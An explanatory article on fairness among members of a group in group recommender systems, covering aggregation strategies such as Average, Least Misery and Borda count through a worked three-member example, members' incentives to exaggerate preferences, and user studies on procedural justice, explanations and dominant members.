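# Fairness among the members of a group in group recommendation: measuring the gap between the least and most satisfied users

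## What a group recommender does

A group recommender is software that suggests items to people who will use them together, such as a film for friends, a restaurant for colleagues, or songs for the passengers in a car. It grew out of ordinary recommender systems, which pick films, songs or products for one person at a time. The members of a group rarely want exactly the same thing, but they share one recommendation, so some get less of what they like than others. Researchers who study fairness within groups measure this difference and look for ways to reduce it.

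Group recommenders are older than streaming. *Recommendation to Groups*, a 2007 survey by Jameson and Smyth, lists fifteen of them. MusicFX chose the music for whoever was exercising in a gym, Pocket RestaurantFinder helped colleagues agree on a place to eat, and PolyLens suggested films to people going to the cinema together.

Large consumer apps now offer much the same service. Spotify runs Jam, a shared listening session in which everyone adds to one queue and the app recommends songs for the group. Jam reached 100 million listening hours a month in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Spotify Jam reaches 100 million monthly listening hours*, and Spotify has since reported that Jam's daily users more than doubled in a year. Those hours include songs that people queued by hand, so they overstate how much listening a group recommender shaped. They average about eight minutes a month for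 each of the 751 million monthly Spotify users that Engadget's *Spotify now has more than 750 million monthly users* gives for the end of 2025. In *New ways for friends and families to discover, share, and connect* (2025), TikTok announced a Shared Feed, which gives two people fifteen videos a day chosen to suit them both.

### Predicting a score for each person

Suppose three friends want to watch a film together. A group recommender usually starts by considering each friend separately and predicting a relevance score for each film, which measures how well the film suits that person. The score is usually written s(u, i), for user u and item i. On a scale from 0 to 5, a score of 4.5 means the system predicts that the friend will like the film very much.

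The system has to predict ratings because people have rated very few of the available items. MovieLens 1M, a standard research dataset, contains about a million ratings of some 3,700 films by some 6,000 people, which is under 5 per cent of the possible ratings. Collaborative filtering predicts the missing ratings from other people's ratings. In its simplest form, it finds users whose past ratings resemble yours and assumes that you will like what they liked.

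Matrix factorisation, a more common method in this research, describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers, perhaps thirty. The system predicts a user's score for a film by multiplying the two lists pair by pair and adding up the results. Training adjusts all the numbers until these sums are close to the ratings people gave. The system then uses the same calculation to predict scores for films that nobody in the group has seen.

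These predicted scores can be wrong, and the error can fall mainly on one member of the group. *Evaluating Group Recommender Systems* (Trattner, Said and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example. Three members would rate one item 4.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and a second item 2.5, 4.5 and 4.0, so on average the group prefers the first. The system predicts 3.4, 3.7 and 4.4 for the first item and 3.8, 4.4 and 3.9 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. This hurts the first member most, who gets an item they would rate 2.5 although the system predicted 3.8. Any measure of fairness computed from predicted scores can be wrong for the same reason.

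### Three ways to serve a group

Once the system has the scores, it still has to produce one recommendation for all three people. Jameson and Smyth sorted the methods for doing this into three types, and their classification is still in use.

The simplest method is to merge individual lists. The system picks the few best items for each member, as it would for a lone user, and pools them. *Algorithms for Group Recommendation* (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which five people are choosing among ten travel destinations and the system takes the top two for each. The pooled list includes Vienna, which two of the five would rate 5.0 and another only 1.0. It leaves out Cape Town, which is in nobody's top two but which nobody would rate below 3.1. Merging has no way to find an option acceptable to everyone, and the group must choose from the pooled list without help.

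Jameson and Smyth dismissed merging after a page, remarking that group recommenders rarely even considered it. Some consumer apps do use it. Instagram's Blend, a joint video feed for friends, shows "reels picked for each person", according to a company statement quoted in ETCentric's *Meta Brings ‘Blend’ Custom Video Feed Feature to Instagram* (2025). Spotify has a playlist for two people, also named Blend. According to Spotify's *A Look Behind Blend*, its engineers could favour songs that both people would probably accept, or each person's favourites even if the other disliked them. They leaned towards the favourites, on the advice of employees and the company's data curation team. That choice is easier to defend for a playlist than for a film, because a song lasts only a few minutes.

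A second family of methods predicts every member's score for each film and combines these into a group score, for example by taking the mean. The system then recommends the films with the highest group scores. PolyLens used the lowest member score instead of the mean. The rule for combining scores is called an aggregation strategy, and it largely determines whose preferences are overridden when members disagree.

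The third family builds a model of the group itself and predicts scores for the group as if it were one user. Early systems did this by blending the members' profiles. Let's Browse, which suggested web pages to people browsing together, described each person by weighted keywords and added up the weights. Members can inspect and negotiate a group model before it produces any recommendations, and the system need not keep a revealing profile of each person. Jameson and Smyth also report a warning from the designers of PolyLens that a group model may recommend a film that every member is predicted to dislike. Averaging the members' predicted scores would give that film a low group score.

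Newer systems learn the group model from records of what groups chose. *AgentGR* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks that learn how much weight each member carries, followed by networks that represent the links among users, groups and items as a graph. In the paper's own system, language models play the members and discuss the decision. Zhou, Guo and colleagues report gains of at least 9.74 per cent over the best earlier methods on standard accuracy measures.

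Reported gains in this area may be overstated, however. Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, retrained five recent learned models, all older than AgentGR, and found a flaw in how researchers had scored them. A typical test mixes one item that the group chose with a hundred that it did not, and checks how high the model ranks the chosen item. Several of the published programs squeezed scores into the range from 0 to 1 during training, which left many items with exactly equal scores. The test code listed the chosen item first, and its sorting routine tended to leave tied items in their original order, so a tie usually counted as a success. AlignGroup, a 2024 model, ranked the chosen item first in 79 per cent of tests if every tie went in its favour and in 0.3 per cent if every tie went against it. When Ma and Cheng broke ties at random and averaged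 the results, many of the published improvements shrank substantially and the ranking of the methods changed.

Data on group choices are also scarce. One of the two benchmarks in that study, drawn from the Chinese travel site Mafengwo, has 3,595 recorded choices by 995 groups, an average of fewer than four per group. A new group, such as three friends choosing their first film together, has no recorded choices.

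A deeper problem for fairness is that a model trained on groups' past choices learns to reproduce those choices, along with any unequal influence among members that shaped them. If one friend always gets their way, the most accurate model will keep favouring that friend. *AgentGR* includes a component designed to identify the group's leader. *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (2026) describes a model that learns each user's tastes both alone and in company to measure how far the user adapts to others, then gives priority to the members who adapt least. This may well predict what the group will choose, but it disadvantages easy-going members when used to decide whose tastes to satisfy.

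Combining scores item by item is still the most common approach in the literature, and it suits the study of fairness best because it keeps a separate, visible score for every member.

### A worked example: three members, five items

*Ensuring Fairness in Group Recommendations by Rank-Sensitive Balancing of Relevance* (Kaya, Bridge and Tintarev, 2020) uses an example small enough to check by hand. It has three group members, u1 to u3, and five candidate items, i1 to i5, which could be films. The table gives the predicted relevance scores on a scale from 0 to 5.

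| Item | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| i2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| i3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| i4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| i5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Kaya and colleagues count an item as relevant to a member if the score is at least 4. u1 has four relevant items, u2 has three, and u3 has only one, i4, which is the item u2 likes least. Because u1 and u2 agree on almost everything else, u3 is the member at risk of being left unsatisfied.

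A recommender normally returns a top-N list, which contains N items in order of preference. Research systems often set N to 10 or 20; here N is 3. Each member also has a personal top-N list, which the system would show them if they were alone. For u2, this list is i1, i2, i3. For u3, it starts with i4 and i3, and then i1 and i2 tie for third place.

To compare how well one shared list serves different people, researchers need a figure for the whole list. Member utility is that figure: how good the recommended list is for one member. Several definitions exist. A common and simple one is the mean relevance of the items in the list,

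utility of list L for member u = (sum of s(u, i) over the items i in L) ÷ N.

For the list i1, i2, i3, u1's scores are 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0, which total 13.5 and give a utility of 4.5. u2 has the same total and utility. u3's scores are 2.5, 2.5 and 3.0, which total 8.0 and give a utility of about 2.67, and none of them reaches the threshold of 4. Replacing i3 with i4 leaves u1's utility at 4.5, lowers u2's to 3.67 and raises u3's to 3.33. The min-max gap, the highest member utility minus the lowest, shrinks from 1.83 to 1.17. Mean utility falls only slightly, from 3.89 to 3.83, but u2 is the only member who loses utility and may not consider the loss small.

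The table also shows that equal utility can be impossible for reasons unrelated to the group. Even if u3 chose all three items alone, u3's mean would be only 3.5, because the system has found just one film that u3 would enjoy a lot. u1's mean could reach 4.5.

Defining utility as a mean ignores the order of the list, so a member whose one good item comes last gets the same score as if it came first. It also assumes that the group consumes the whole list. This is roughly true of a playlist, but friends given a list of three films will probably watch only one, and the mean then describes how much each member likes the options better than how much they like the film they watch.

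### The other meaning of "group fairness"

In most writing on recommender systems, "group fairness" means fairness between demographic groups, such as women and men or younger and older users, rather than among the members of one group choosing together. People in these demographic groups are spread across a whole platform and are mostly strangers to one another. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, call a characteristic that defines such groups, such as gender or age, a sensitive attribute. A typical concern is a job site that steers women towards lower-paid occupations than men. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, describe the aim as similar treatment for all such groups, and contrast it with individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar individuals.

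A system can treat groups almost equally while treating individuals very unequally. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, had language models recommend films to 620 MovieLens users, whom they divided into twelve groups by combinations of gender, age and occupation. They measured inequality in recommendation quality with the Gini index, on which 0 means perfect equality and values near 1 mean that a few people get nearly everything. For one model, GLM-4-9B, the index was 0.13 between the groups and 0.71 between individuals. Part of this difference comes from averaging. Only about 38 per cent of users had even one correct film in their ten recommendations, so most individuals scored zero, and the group averages hide those zeros. A platform that looked only at the averages would still have concluded that it was treating people reasonably equally.

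Fairness among three friends choosing a film is closer to individual fairness, since it compares people and needs no demographic data. Vassøy and Langseth left group recommendation out of their survey as a specialised field, but noted that most of the fairness concepts they cover could also apply within a group. Users of a platform each receive their own list, so one user's list can improve without making another's worse. The friends, however, share a single list with a fixed number of places. In the worked example, adding i4 for u3 required removing i3, which left u2 less satisfied.

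## How separate preferences are combined, and who is overridden

Swapping i3 for i4 helped u3 and hurt u2. Whether a group recommender makes such a swap depends on its aggregation strategy. Most strategies come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and are simple enough to work out by hand. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) use them instead of neural networks in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, partly because the calculation is transparent.

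No strategy suits every group. *Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO* (2025) argues that no choice will make all members equally happy and that the problem has no unique best solution. The strategy therefore affects what a group is recommended, even when nobody chooses it deliberately. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) reports that a language model given no rule can produce recommendations that resemble an established strategy.

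Waterschoot and colleagues sort the strategies by the scores they use. Consensus-based strategies use every member's score. Borderline strategies use only some of the scores, typically the highest or the lowest. Majority-based strategies select the items or ratings with the most support. The table shows eight strategies applied to the five films in the worked example, where s(u, i) is member u's score for item i.

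| Strategy | Type | Score of item i for the group | First three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | consensus | sum of s(u, i) over members ÷ number of members | i1, i2, i3 |
| Average Without Misery | consensus | the same mean, only for items that every member scores above a threshold (here 2) | i1, i2, i3 |
| Turn-taking | consensus | none: members pick their best remaining item in turn | i1, i2, i4 |
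| Least Misery | borderline | lowest s(u, i) | i3, then i1 and i2 tied |
| Most Pleasure | borderline | highest s(u, i) | i1 and i4 tied, then i2 |
| Approval Voting | majority | number of members with s(u, i) at or above a threshold (here 4) | i1, i2, i3 and i4 all tied |
| Majority | majority | the score that most members give | i1, i2, i3 |
| Borda count | majority | sum of points for the item's place in each member's ranking | i1, i2, i3 |

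Five of the eight return i1, i2 and i3 in some order, so u3 gets no film they would rate 4 or higher.

### Strategies that use every score

The Average strategy gives i1 a mean of 4.17, i2 3.83, i3 3.67, i4 3.5 and i5 1.5. u3's favourite, i4, is left off the list, a sixth of a point short.

Average has the weakness that enthusiasm from most members can outweigh strong dislike from one. If nine people in a group of ten score a film 5 and the tenth scores it 0, the mean is 4.5. Felfernig and colleagues point out that this gets worse as groups grow, because each opinion counts for less. In their travel example, Average ranks Vienna, with a mean of 3.8, just ahead of Cape Town, with 3.7, even though one traveller would rate Vienna 1.0. Puthiya Parambath, Vijayakumar and Chawla (2018), in *SAGA*, make the related objection that averaging disregards disagreement. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same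 mean as 5, 3 and 1.

Some variants penalise low scores. The Multiplicative strategy does this by multiplying the members' scores instead of adding them. Films i3 and i4 have nearly equal sums, 11 and 10.5, but their products are 48 and 30, because u2's score of 1.5 lowers i4's product. Average Without Misery goes further to spare members misery, dropping any item that some member scores at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 2, it drops i4 because of u2's score, which removes the only film u3 would really enjoy. With a threshold of 2.5, only i3 remains and the system cannot fill a list of three.

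In turn-taking, members pick their best remaining item one after another, without computing a group score, and whoever picked last in one round picks first in the next. Papers usually call this strategy "Fairness", or FAI, but its results are not necessarily fair. If u1 starts, u1 takes i1. u2 also wanted i1, so u2 takes i2, and then u3 takes i4. Everyone now has a film they would rate 4 or more, although u3 has to wait until third place for it. All six possible turn orders select i1, i2 and i4, so changing the order only rearranges the list. That matters a great deal, however, if the friends watch only the first film.

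Turn-taking has other weaknesses. It guarantees everyone a pick only if the list is at least as long as the group. With eight members and three places, five people get no turn. It also ignores how much the others dislike a pick, so u2 gets a film they would rate 1.5. Finally, people with similar tastes benefit from one another's turns. For example, u1 would rate all three films 4 or more, partly because u2 picks a film u1 also likes.

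In offline tests, turn-taking gave more members a film they were known to like than Average did. Kaya and colleagues formed groups of eight from randomly chosen MovieLens users, hid a fifth of each user's ratings from the system, and recommended twenty films to each group. They then counted the members who had given none of those films a hidden rating of 4 or more. The share was 28 per cent under Average and 23 per cent under turn-taking, but turn-taking placed relevant films slightly lower in the list on average. In groups with similar tastes, turn-taking placed relevant films higher than Average did and left only 8 per cent of members without one, against 15 per cent for Average. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because a member may like a film they never rated.

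### Strategies that use only the lowest or highest score

Least Misery ranks each item by the lowest score any group member gives it. i3 comes first with 3.0, i1 and i2 tie at 2.5, and i4 follows with 1.5.

Putting i3 first shows why critics say this strategy favours mediocre items. i3 is no member's favourite. As the opening film, it gives u3 half a point more than i1 would, but gives u1 and u2 a full point less each. Felfernig and colleagues warn that Least Misery can select items that nobody hates but nobody really likes. In their travel example, though, the loss is small. Least Misery picks New York, with a mean of 4.0, and Average picks Beijing, with 4.2.

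Least Misery also gives every member something close to a veto. u2's score of 1.5 keeps i4 off the list whatever u1 and u3 think of it. As a result, u3 gets the same three films as under Average, even though Least Misery is designed to protect the unhappiest member. Such vetoes are more likely in larger groups, because there is a greater chance that someone dislikes any given item. Kaya and colleagues also tested Least Misery, but they left out its results because it did consistently worse than every other method.

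Most Pleasure does the opposite and ranks items by their highest score. In the example, this happens to help u3, because i4 ties with i1 at 5.0, but it leaves u2 worse off if the tie-break puts i4 first. In the travel example, Most Pleasure rates Yosemite as highly as Beijing because one traveller would give it 5.0, even though the other four would give it between 1.6 and 3.4.

### Strategies that count support

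Approval Voting counts the members who would be content with an item, meaning those who score it at or above a threshold. The result depends heavily on that threshold. With a threshold of 4, i1 to i4 tie with two supporters each. With a threshold of 3, i3 wins because it is the only film that all three members score at least 3.

The majority strategy gives each item the score that most members gave it, then recommends the item with the highest group score. Members u1 and u2 give identical scores to i1, i2 and i3, so their scores become the group's scores and u3's have no effect. All three members score i4 differently, so it has no majority score. This will happen often when a system predicts scores to one or two decimal places, so the strategy works better with whole-star ratings. Felfernig and colleagues class it as borderline because it uses only some of the scores.

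The Borda count replaces scores with rankings. With five items, a member's favourite earns 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0, and tied items share their points equally. u1 scores i3 and i4 the same, so each gets 1.5 points, halfway between 2 and 1. The totals are 9.5 for i1, 7.5 for i2, 6.5 for i3, 5.5 for i4 and 1 for i5. Rankings stop members who use the whole scale from having more influence than those who rate everything 3 or 4, but they also discard how strongly members feel. u2 gives i4 no points because they rank it last, and would give it none even if they quite liked it.

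### Choosing items one at a time or as a list

Apart from turn-taking, all these strategies score each film without regard to what is already on the list. u1 and u2 therefore outnumber u3 not only on the first film but also on the second and third. Kaya and colleagues argue that a list can treat someone unfairly as a whole even if each choice is fair when taken alone.

*From Group Recommendations to Group Formation* (Basu Roy, Lakshmanan and Liu, 2015) describes several ways to turn a group's scores for single items into a score for a list, including using the top item's score, using the last item's score, and adding up all the scores. Under Least Misery, an item's group score is the lowest score any member gives it. Adding up these scores gives 2.5 + 2.5 + 3.0 = 8.0 for the list i1, i2, i3 and 2.5 + 3.0 + 1.5 = 7.0 for the list i1, i3, i4, so the list without i4 scores higher.

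Adding up each member's own scores first, and then taking the lowest total, reverses the ranking of the two lists. The worst-served member gets 8.0 from i1, i2, i3 and 10.5 from i1, i3, i4. The ranking changes because the low scores in the second list belong to different people, with u3 the least happy with i1 and i3, and u2 with i4. Adding those three scores together treats them as if they all belonged to one person. Of the ten possible sets of three films, i1, i3 and i4 is the best for the worst-served member, but Least Misery does not select it.

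With Average, the order of the steps makes no difference, since the films with the highest means always form the list with the highest mean utility. Average overrides u3 because it maximises mean utility, so considering the whole list would not help u3 unless the aim also changed.

A system usually cannot compare every possible list, since choosing ten items from a hundred candidates gives about 17 trillion sets. It can instead add one item at a time while keeping track of what each member already has. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues do this through diminishing returns, so that once the list contains something relevant to one member, another item for that member adds less than an item for somebody else.

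As a simple illustration of the principle, suppose a member's first relevant film adds 1 point, the second adds half a point and the third adds a third of a point. Films i1 to i4 would each add 2 points at first, because each is relevant to two members, so the tie is broken by choosing i1, which has the highest mean. Next, i2 or i3 would add half a point for each of u1 and u2, for a total of 1. i4 would add half a point for u1 and a full point for u3, for a total of 1.5, so it takes second place. *SAGA* uses a more elaborate formula based on how similar items are to one another, and many algorithms designed for fairness keep a similar running total for each member.

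Balancing a list helps only if the group uses more than one item from it. If three friends will watch a single film, no second film can compensate u3. A travel agency can also choose who goes in which group. Basu Roy and colleagues imagine one that divides several hundred customers among 25 tours so that each group gets a plan its members like. They prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time, and they offer faster approximations.

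### Exaggerating to get a better result

So far the scores have reflected the members' true preferences, but a member who expects to lose has a reason to exaggerate, and a veto makes exaggeration effective. If members type in their own scores, u3 can report 1 for i1, i2 and i3 and leave the other scores unchanged. The Least Misery scores of those three films then fall to 1, below i4's 1.5, so i4 moves from fourth place to first. By the members' true scores, the total value of the list rises from 8.0 to at least 10.0 for u3 and falls from 13.5 to 11.0 or less for u2.

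u2 can retaliate by reporting 0 for i4, which pushes it off the list again. By then the reported scores say little about what either of them likes.

Average can be manipulated in the same way. u3's false scores would lift i4 from fourth place to second, and reporting 0 instead of 1 would lift it to first. Turn-taking allows a subtler manipulation, in which a member leaves a shared favourite for someone else to pick and uses their own turn on another item. Suppose two people choose two films from three. The first scores them A 5, B 4, C 1, and the second scores them A 5, B 1, C 4. If both pick honestly, the first takes A and the second takes C, which gives the first person a total of 6. If the first person takes B instead, the second takes A, and the first person's total rises to 9.

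*More Than the Sum of Its Members* (Jameson, 2004) describes an early version of MusicFX, a system that chose music for a gym. That version removed any genre that anyone present had marked as "hated". Some users who disliked what was playing changed their rating of it to "hated", which forced an immediate change of channel.

Friends may be less likely to exaggerate their preferences. Jameson asked 22 students, all from technical subjects, to fill in their hotel preferences while looking at those of an imaginary travelling companion. Very few felt inclined to exaggerate or suspected that their friends would, though most said they would worry about it in a group with less trust. The students tended to move their answers towards the companion's to make agreement easier. This is also misreporting, and it disadvantages the person being polite, because the system has no record of what they gave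 up.

Members probably find it harder to exaggerate their preferences when a system predicts their scores from past behaviour. They would have to rate films falsely in advance, which would also make their solo recommendations worse.

Some rules remove the incentive to exaggerate in limited settings. Jameson's prototype, Travel Decision Forum, helped people agree on what they wanted from a holiday, and one of its options was the median. If three travellers rate how much they want a sauna, the middle rating becomes the group's. Someone whose honest rating is the lowest cannot lower the median by exaggerating. But the median also ignores real dislike, such as a traveller's strong objection to a beauty farm in one of Jameson's examples.

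The median also stops protecting against exaggerated scores when a system uses it to rank films. Suppose one member scores film A 5, another scores it 1, and both score film B 4. The third member's true scores are 3 for A and 2 for B. The medians are then 3 for A and 4 for B, so B wins. If the third member reports 5 for A instead, A's median rises to 5 and A wins, as that member wanted.

Jameson also looked at computer-designed rules meant to resist manipulation and benefit the group as a whole. Without further constraints, these rules could treat members differently, involve chance, or propose a rating higher than anyone had asked for. Versions constrained to avoid these problems were still harder for people to understand than the median.

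*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that the difficulty of preventing false rankings is general. In its model, each member submits a ranking and wants the group's ranking to agree with their own on as many pairs of items as possible. A rule is strategyproof if no member can ever bring the group's ranking closer to their true ranking by submitting a false one. With at least five items and an even number of members, no strategyproof rule can meet two modest requirements, which are to treat all members alike and to rank one item above another whenever every member does. The same holds with four items when the number of members is a multiple of four.

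The theorem does not cover a group of three, and Lederer found that suitable rules exist for three or five members ranking four items. However, those rules must sometimes go against the majority, because with four items and three or more members, no strategyproof rule can adopt the majority's ranking every time the majority has a consistent one. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) contains a similar impossibility theorem for collective judgements more broadly, and notes that averaging can give members of an expert panel a reason to misstate their estimates.

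Copying one member's ranking overrides everyone else, but it is strategyproof because that member has no reason to lie and nobody else's report affects the result. Felfernig and colleagues list such a strategy as Most Respected Person.

If some manipulation is unavoidable, a designer can still ask how much a member could gain from it. Lederer measures this by counting the pairs of items on which the group's ranking agrees with the member's true ranking. Under the Borda count, a member who manipulates can in the worst case raise that number from zero to about a quarter of the square of the number of items. With ten items, that is roughly 25 of the 45 pairs.

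The least manipulable rule in Lederer's analysis is a close relative of Least Misery. It orders items by the worst rank that any member gives them. With m items, a false report can multiply a member's agreement by at most m − 2, which is still a lot for a long list. In the worked example, u3 could give three films a score of 1, but could rank only one film last. Because u2 already ranks i4 last, u3 can bring at most one of the other favourites down to last place too, so i4 can do no better than tie for third. Asking for rankings would therefore make the veto harder to abuse, but rankings would not distinguish a film that u2 hates from one that u2 merely likes least.

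## Why overridden members feel unfairly treated

If the three friends watch the films on Average's list, u1 and u2 see three films they like and u3 sees none. u3 might object that the others got more, that nobody asked for u3's opinion, that nobody explained the choice, or that the same thing happened last week. A more balanced list would address the first objection, but u3 could still resent having had no say and no explanation.

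Psychologists distinguish distributive justice, which concerns whether people get fair shares, from procedural justice, which concerns whether they think the process was fair. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) draws on the work of John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who explained procedural justice in terms of control. People judge a result to be fairer if they can influence what the decision-maker considers or can change the decision itself. The same result can therefore seem fair or unfair depending on the procedure. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal added that a fair procedure treats people consistently, "across persons and over time", and lets them correct mistakes.

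### Getting less than the others

Some of the best evidence from real groups comes from Spliddit, a free website that divides rent, chores, goods or credit among people who have each entered their preferences. Its algorithms have mathematical guarantees, such as that nobody splitting rent should prefer another person's room at that person's price. In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) had 55 people use Spliddit in groups of two to five and rate the fairness of the results from 1 to 7. The average was about 5 both for people's own shares and for the group's result, but 30 per cent rated their own share 4 or lower, and 36 per cent rated the group's result that low.

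Many of the objections were about equality. Spliddit is designed to give each person a share that is good by that person's own preferences, but about two-thirds of the participants also expected an even split of the things themselves, such as the same number of snacks or chores for each person. One who received more said, "it's nice that I got more I guess, but it's also not fair".

A group recommender can't divide a film among members, but it can show them how unequally a list suits them. Lee and colleagues tested something similar with 71 people in 23 groups, who used Spliddit to divide snacks and drinks and kept their shares. Everyone then saw a table of all the members' scores and the total value of each person's share. In interviews, 30 participants described uneven totals as unfair. Some who had received their first choice had assumed that everyone else had too, and thought the result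 less fair once they saw that they had done best.

Spliddit maximised the product of the members' totals, but one participant would have preferred it to reduce the range between the highest and lowest totals, "even if the values themselves are not as high as they could be". In group recommendation terms, that participant would have accepted lower utility for a smaller min-max gap.

Members who lose more in a group decision tend to be less satisfied with it, but the size of the loss accounts for only a small part of the differences in satisfaction. In *Researching Individual Satisfaction with Group Decisions in Tourism*, Delic, Neidhardt and colleagues (2017) studied 200 people in university classes. Each person first rated ten European cities as travel destinations. They then met in 55 groups of two to five and agreed on a first and second choice for a trip together. Members were less satisfied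 the further the group's choice was from their own ranking. The correlation was −0.35, which means this distance accounted for about an eighth of the variation in satisfaction.

### Having no say

Lee and Baykal compared an algorithm with ordinary discussion by asking 103 people to divide chores in a messy kitchen, such as mopping the floor, washing dishes and sorting rubbish, and then do them. Sixteen groups used Spliddit's algorithm to divide the chores, and seventeen had up to ten minutes to talk. People who had talked rated the fairness of their own chores 6 out of 7 on average, against 4.76 for those who had used Spliddit. They also thought the division fairer for the group as a whole. Doing the chores did not change these opinions.

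Interviews suggest that taking part made people feel responsible for the result. One participant admitted drawing "the short end of the stick" but still thought the division of chores was fair because they had volunteered for the job. Fourteen of the 53 people in the discussion groups assumed that the others were content because they had accepted their chores.

Having a say may not explain the whole difference in the experiment, because discussion also let people learn what the others wanted, make trades and use their experience. For example, someone who had worked in kitchens offered to squeeze the lemons. Not everyone preferred talking, either. In Lee and Baykal's earlier study, nine of the 55 participants thought Spliddit was fairer because it was impartial, and fourteen valued it as a way to avoid an awkward conversation.

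A group can also use an algorithm but make the final decision itself. In the study by Lee and colleagues, members could try out changes to Spliddit's division and then discuss whether to adopt any. Only 22 per cent of the groups changed the division, but all the groups came to regard it as fair. Seventeen participants said that trying alternatives showed them there might be no better division. Others learned the reasons behind a preference, and one was happy to give up an item after hearing that another member wanted it for a flight. Every group discussed the division at the end, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from being able to change the result and how much from talking about it.

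A film app could offer something similar by letting the friends replace i3 with i4 and see who gains and who loses. This would give u3 a chance to argue their case, though the group might still overrule them.

### Members who dominate

A chance to speak mainly helps the members who use it. Delic and colleagues used a personality questionnaire to identify 72 of their 200 participants as likely to avoid conflict. Among members whose group chose cities far from their own ranking, 24 of the 39 avoiders (62 per cent) were dissatisfied, compared with 24 of the 62 others (39 per cent). Avoiding conflict may not be the whole cause, since 19 of the 24 dissatisfied avoiders were in groups whose members had very different tastes. The researchers also inferred avoidance from personality scores and did not observe who kept quiet.

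In the kitchen experiment, one participant who took the lead early described being "able to get my pick of tasks". Participants who said they usually led groups thought discussion produced a much fairer result for the group than Spliddit did. Those who said they had little influence saw much less difference in fairness between the two.

In *Accounting for Bossy Users in Context-Aware Group Recommendations*, Azzalini, Quintarelli and colleagues try to correct an earlier system of theirs that had learned this kind of imbalance from groups' past choices. That earlier system gives each person an influence score, the share of their past group choices that were among their own favourites. Someone whose groups picked one of their favourites eight times out of ten scores 0.8. The system calculates a separate score for each situation, such as weekday mornings or weekend evenings, and gives members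 with higher scores more weight in the group's average.

This score measures bossiness only indirectly, because a person with popular tastes will often see their favourites chosen without pressuring anyone. In the worked example, u1 and u2 would both score highly simply because they like the same films.

The corrected system, FARGO, keeps the influence weights but multiplies each item's weighted average by a measure of agreement. With scores between 0 and 1, this measure is calculated by subtracting the variance of the members' scores from 1 and raising the result to the power of the group's size. An item that divides the group therefore loses more of its score, especially in a large group.

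The worked example shows a weakness in FARGO's correction, which favours items that members agree on but does not give a quiet member more say. Suppose u1 and u2 each have an influence of 0.8, u3 has 0.2, and all film scores are divided by 5 to run from 0 to 1. The weighted averages are 0.94 for i1, 0.86 for i2, 0.78 for i3 and 0.60 for i4. After the correction they are 0.80, 0.77, 0.76 and 0.46. The film that everyone finds acceptable, i3, nearly catches up with i1, but u3's favourite, i4, falls further behind i2 and i3 because u2 dislikes it.

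Azzalini and colleagues tested FARGO on the viewing records of 7,921 television users. Its top recommendation matched what the group had watched in 38 per cent of cases, against 34 per cent for Average. On music choices by 280 people, the figures were 25 and 12.5 per cent. With three recommendations, FARGO covered members' own favourites less evenly than Average on the television data (a Gini index of 0.10 against 0.08) and slightly more evenly on the music data. The comparison leaves out the earlier system, so it does not show how much the correction itself achieved.

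### Being given no reason

Explanations can make bad news easier to accept. Lee and colleagues cite studies of layoffs in which people judged the decisions fairer when the employer explained how it had made them. Designers of group recommenders hope for a similar effect. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues, 2018) suggests telling members that an item "avoids misery within the group", or tactfully mentioning that a close friend thinks it is an excellent choice.

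In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025) tested whether explanations help people understand a recommendation when one member's tastes differ from everyone else's. They showed 271 people imaginary groups of five friends who had each rated ten restaurants. Each participant saw recommendations made with one of three strategies: summing the ratings, which ranks items as Average does, Least Misery, or Approval Voting. Participants saw no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or the same sentence with a bar chart. Under Least Misery, those given an explanation read that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant.

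After six practice rounds, participants answered six questions that asked them to predict a recommendation, work out what change in the ratings would alter it, and spot incorrect recommendations. On average, they answered 72 per cent correctly and rated their own understanding of the system at 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Neither type of explanation made a significant difference to either measure.

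Participants did better on the questions with Least Misery than with Approval Voting, and felt they understood the sum strategy better than Approval Voting. The hardest task was working out what would have changed the result, which is probably what an overridden member most wants to know. They got this right 52 per cent of the time with no explanation, 54 per cent with text and 53 per cent with text and a chart.

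These results do not rule out that explanations help people like u3. Even participants who got no explanation could see every member's ratings and the restaurants the group had already visited. That may have been explanation enough, and many real apps show much less. The participants were also outsiders who had lost nothing, and the study measured understanding, not fairness. u3 might understand that i1 had the highest total and still resent the choice.

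An explanation can also direct resentment at another member. In *In Pursuit of Satisfaction and the Prevention of Embarrassment*, Masthoff and Gatt asked twelve computing students and staff to imagine a DJ who never played a song they loved. If the DJ used Least Misery, participants were almost certain that somebody in the group hated the song (an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they doubted that most of the group did. Someone with only three friends in the group could quickly work out who hated it.

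People who are shown how a result was reached may also be blamed for it. Once Lee and colleagues' participants could see how their scores had led to the division, twelve of them attributed any unfairness to the scores people had entered rather than to the algorithm. Because the numbers implied that they had done well, seven found it hard to say they were unhappy. One of the seven had wanted something else, but everyone could see that she had received her second choice.

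### Losing again and again

u3 might not mind one disappointing evening, but their tastes will probably be much the same next week. Average treats the members consistently in Leventhal's sense, because it applies the same rule to everyone on every occasion. With the same friends and similar films, however, it will keep overriding the same person. The experiments with Spliddit and the travel groups could not measure how this feels, because each group made its decision in a single session.

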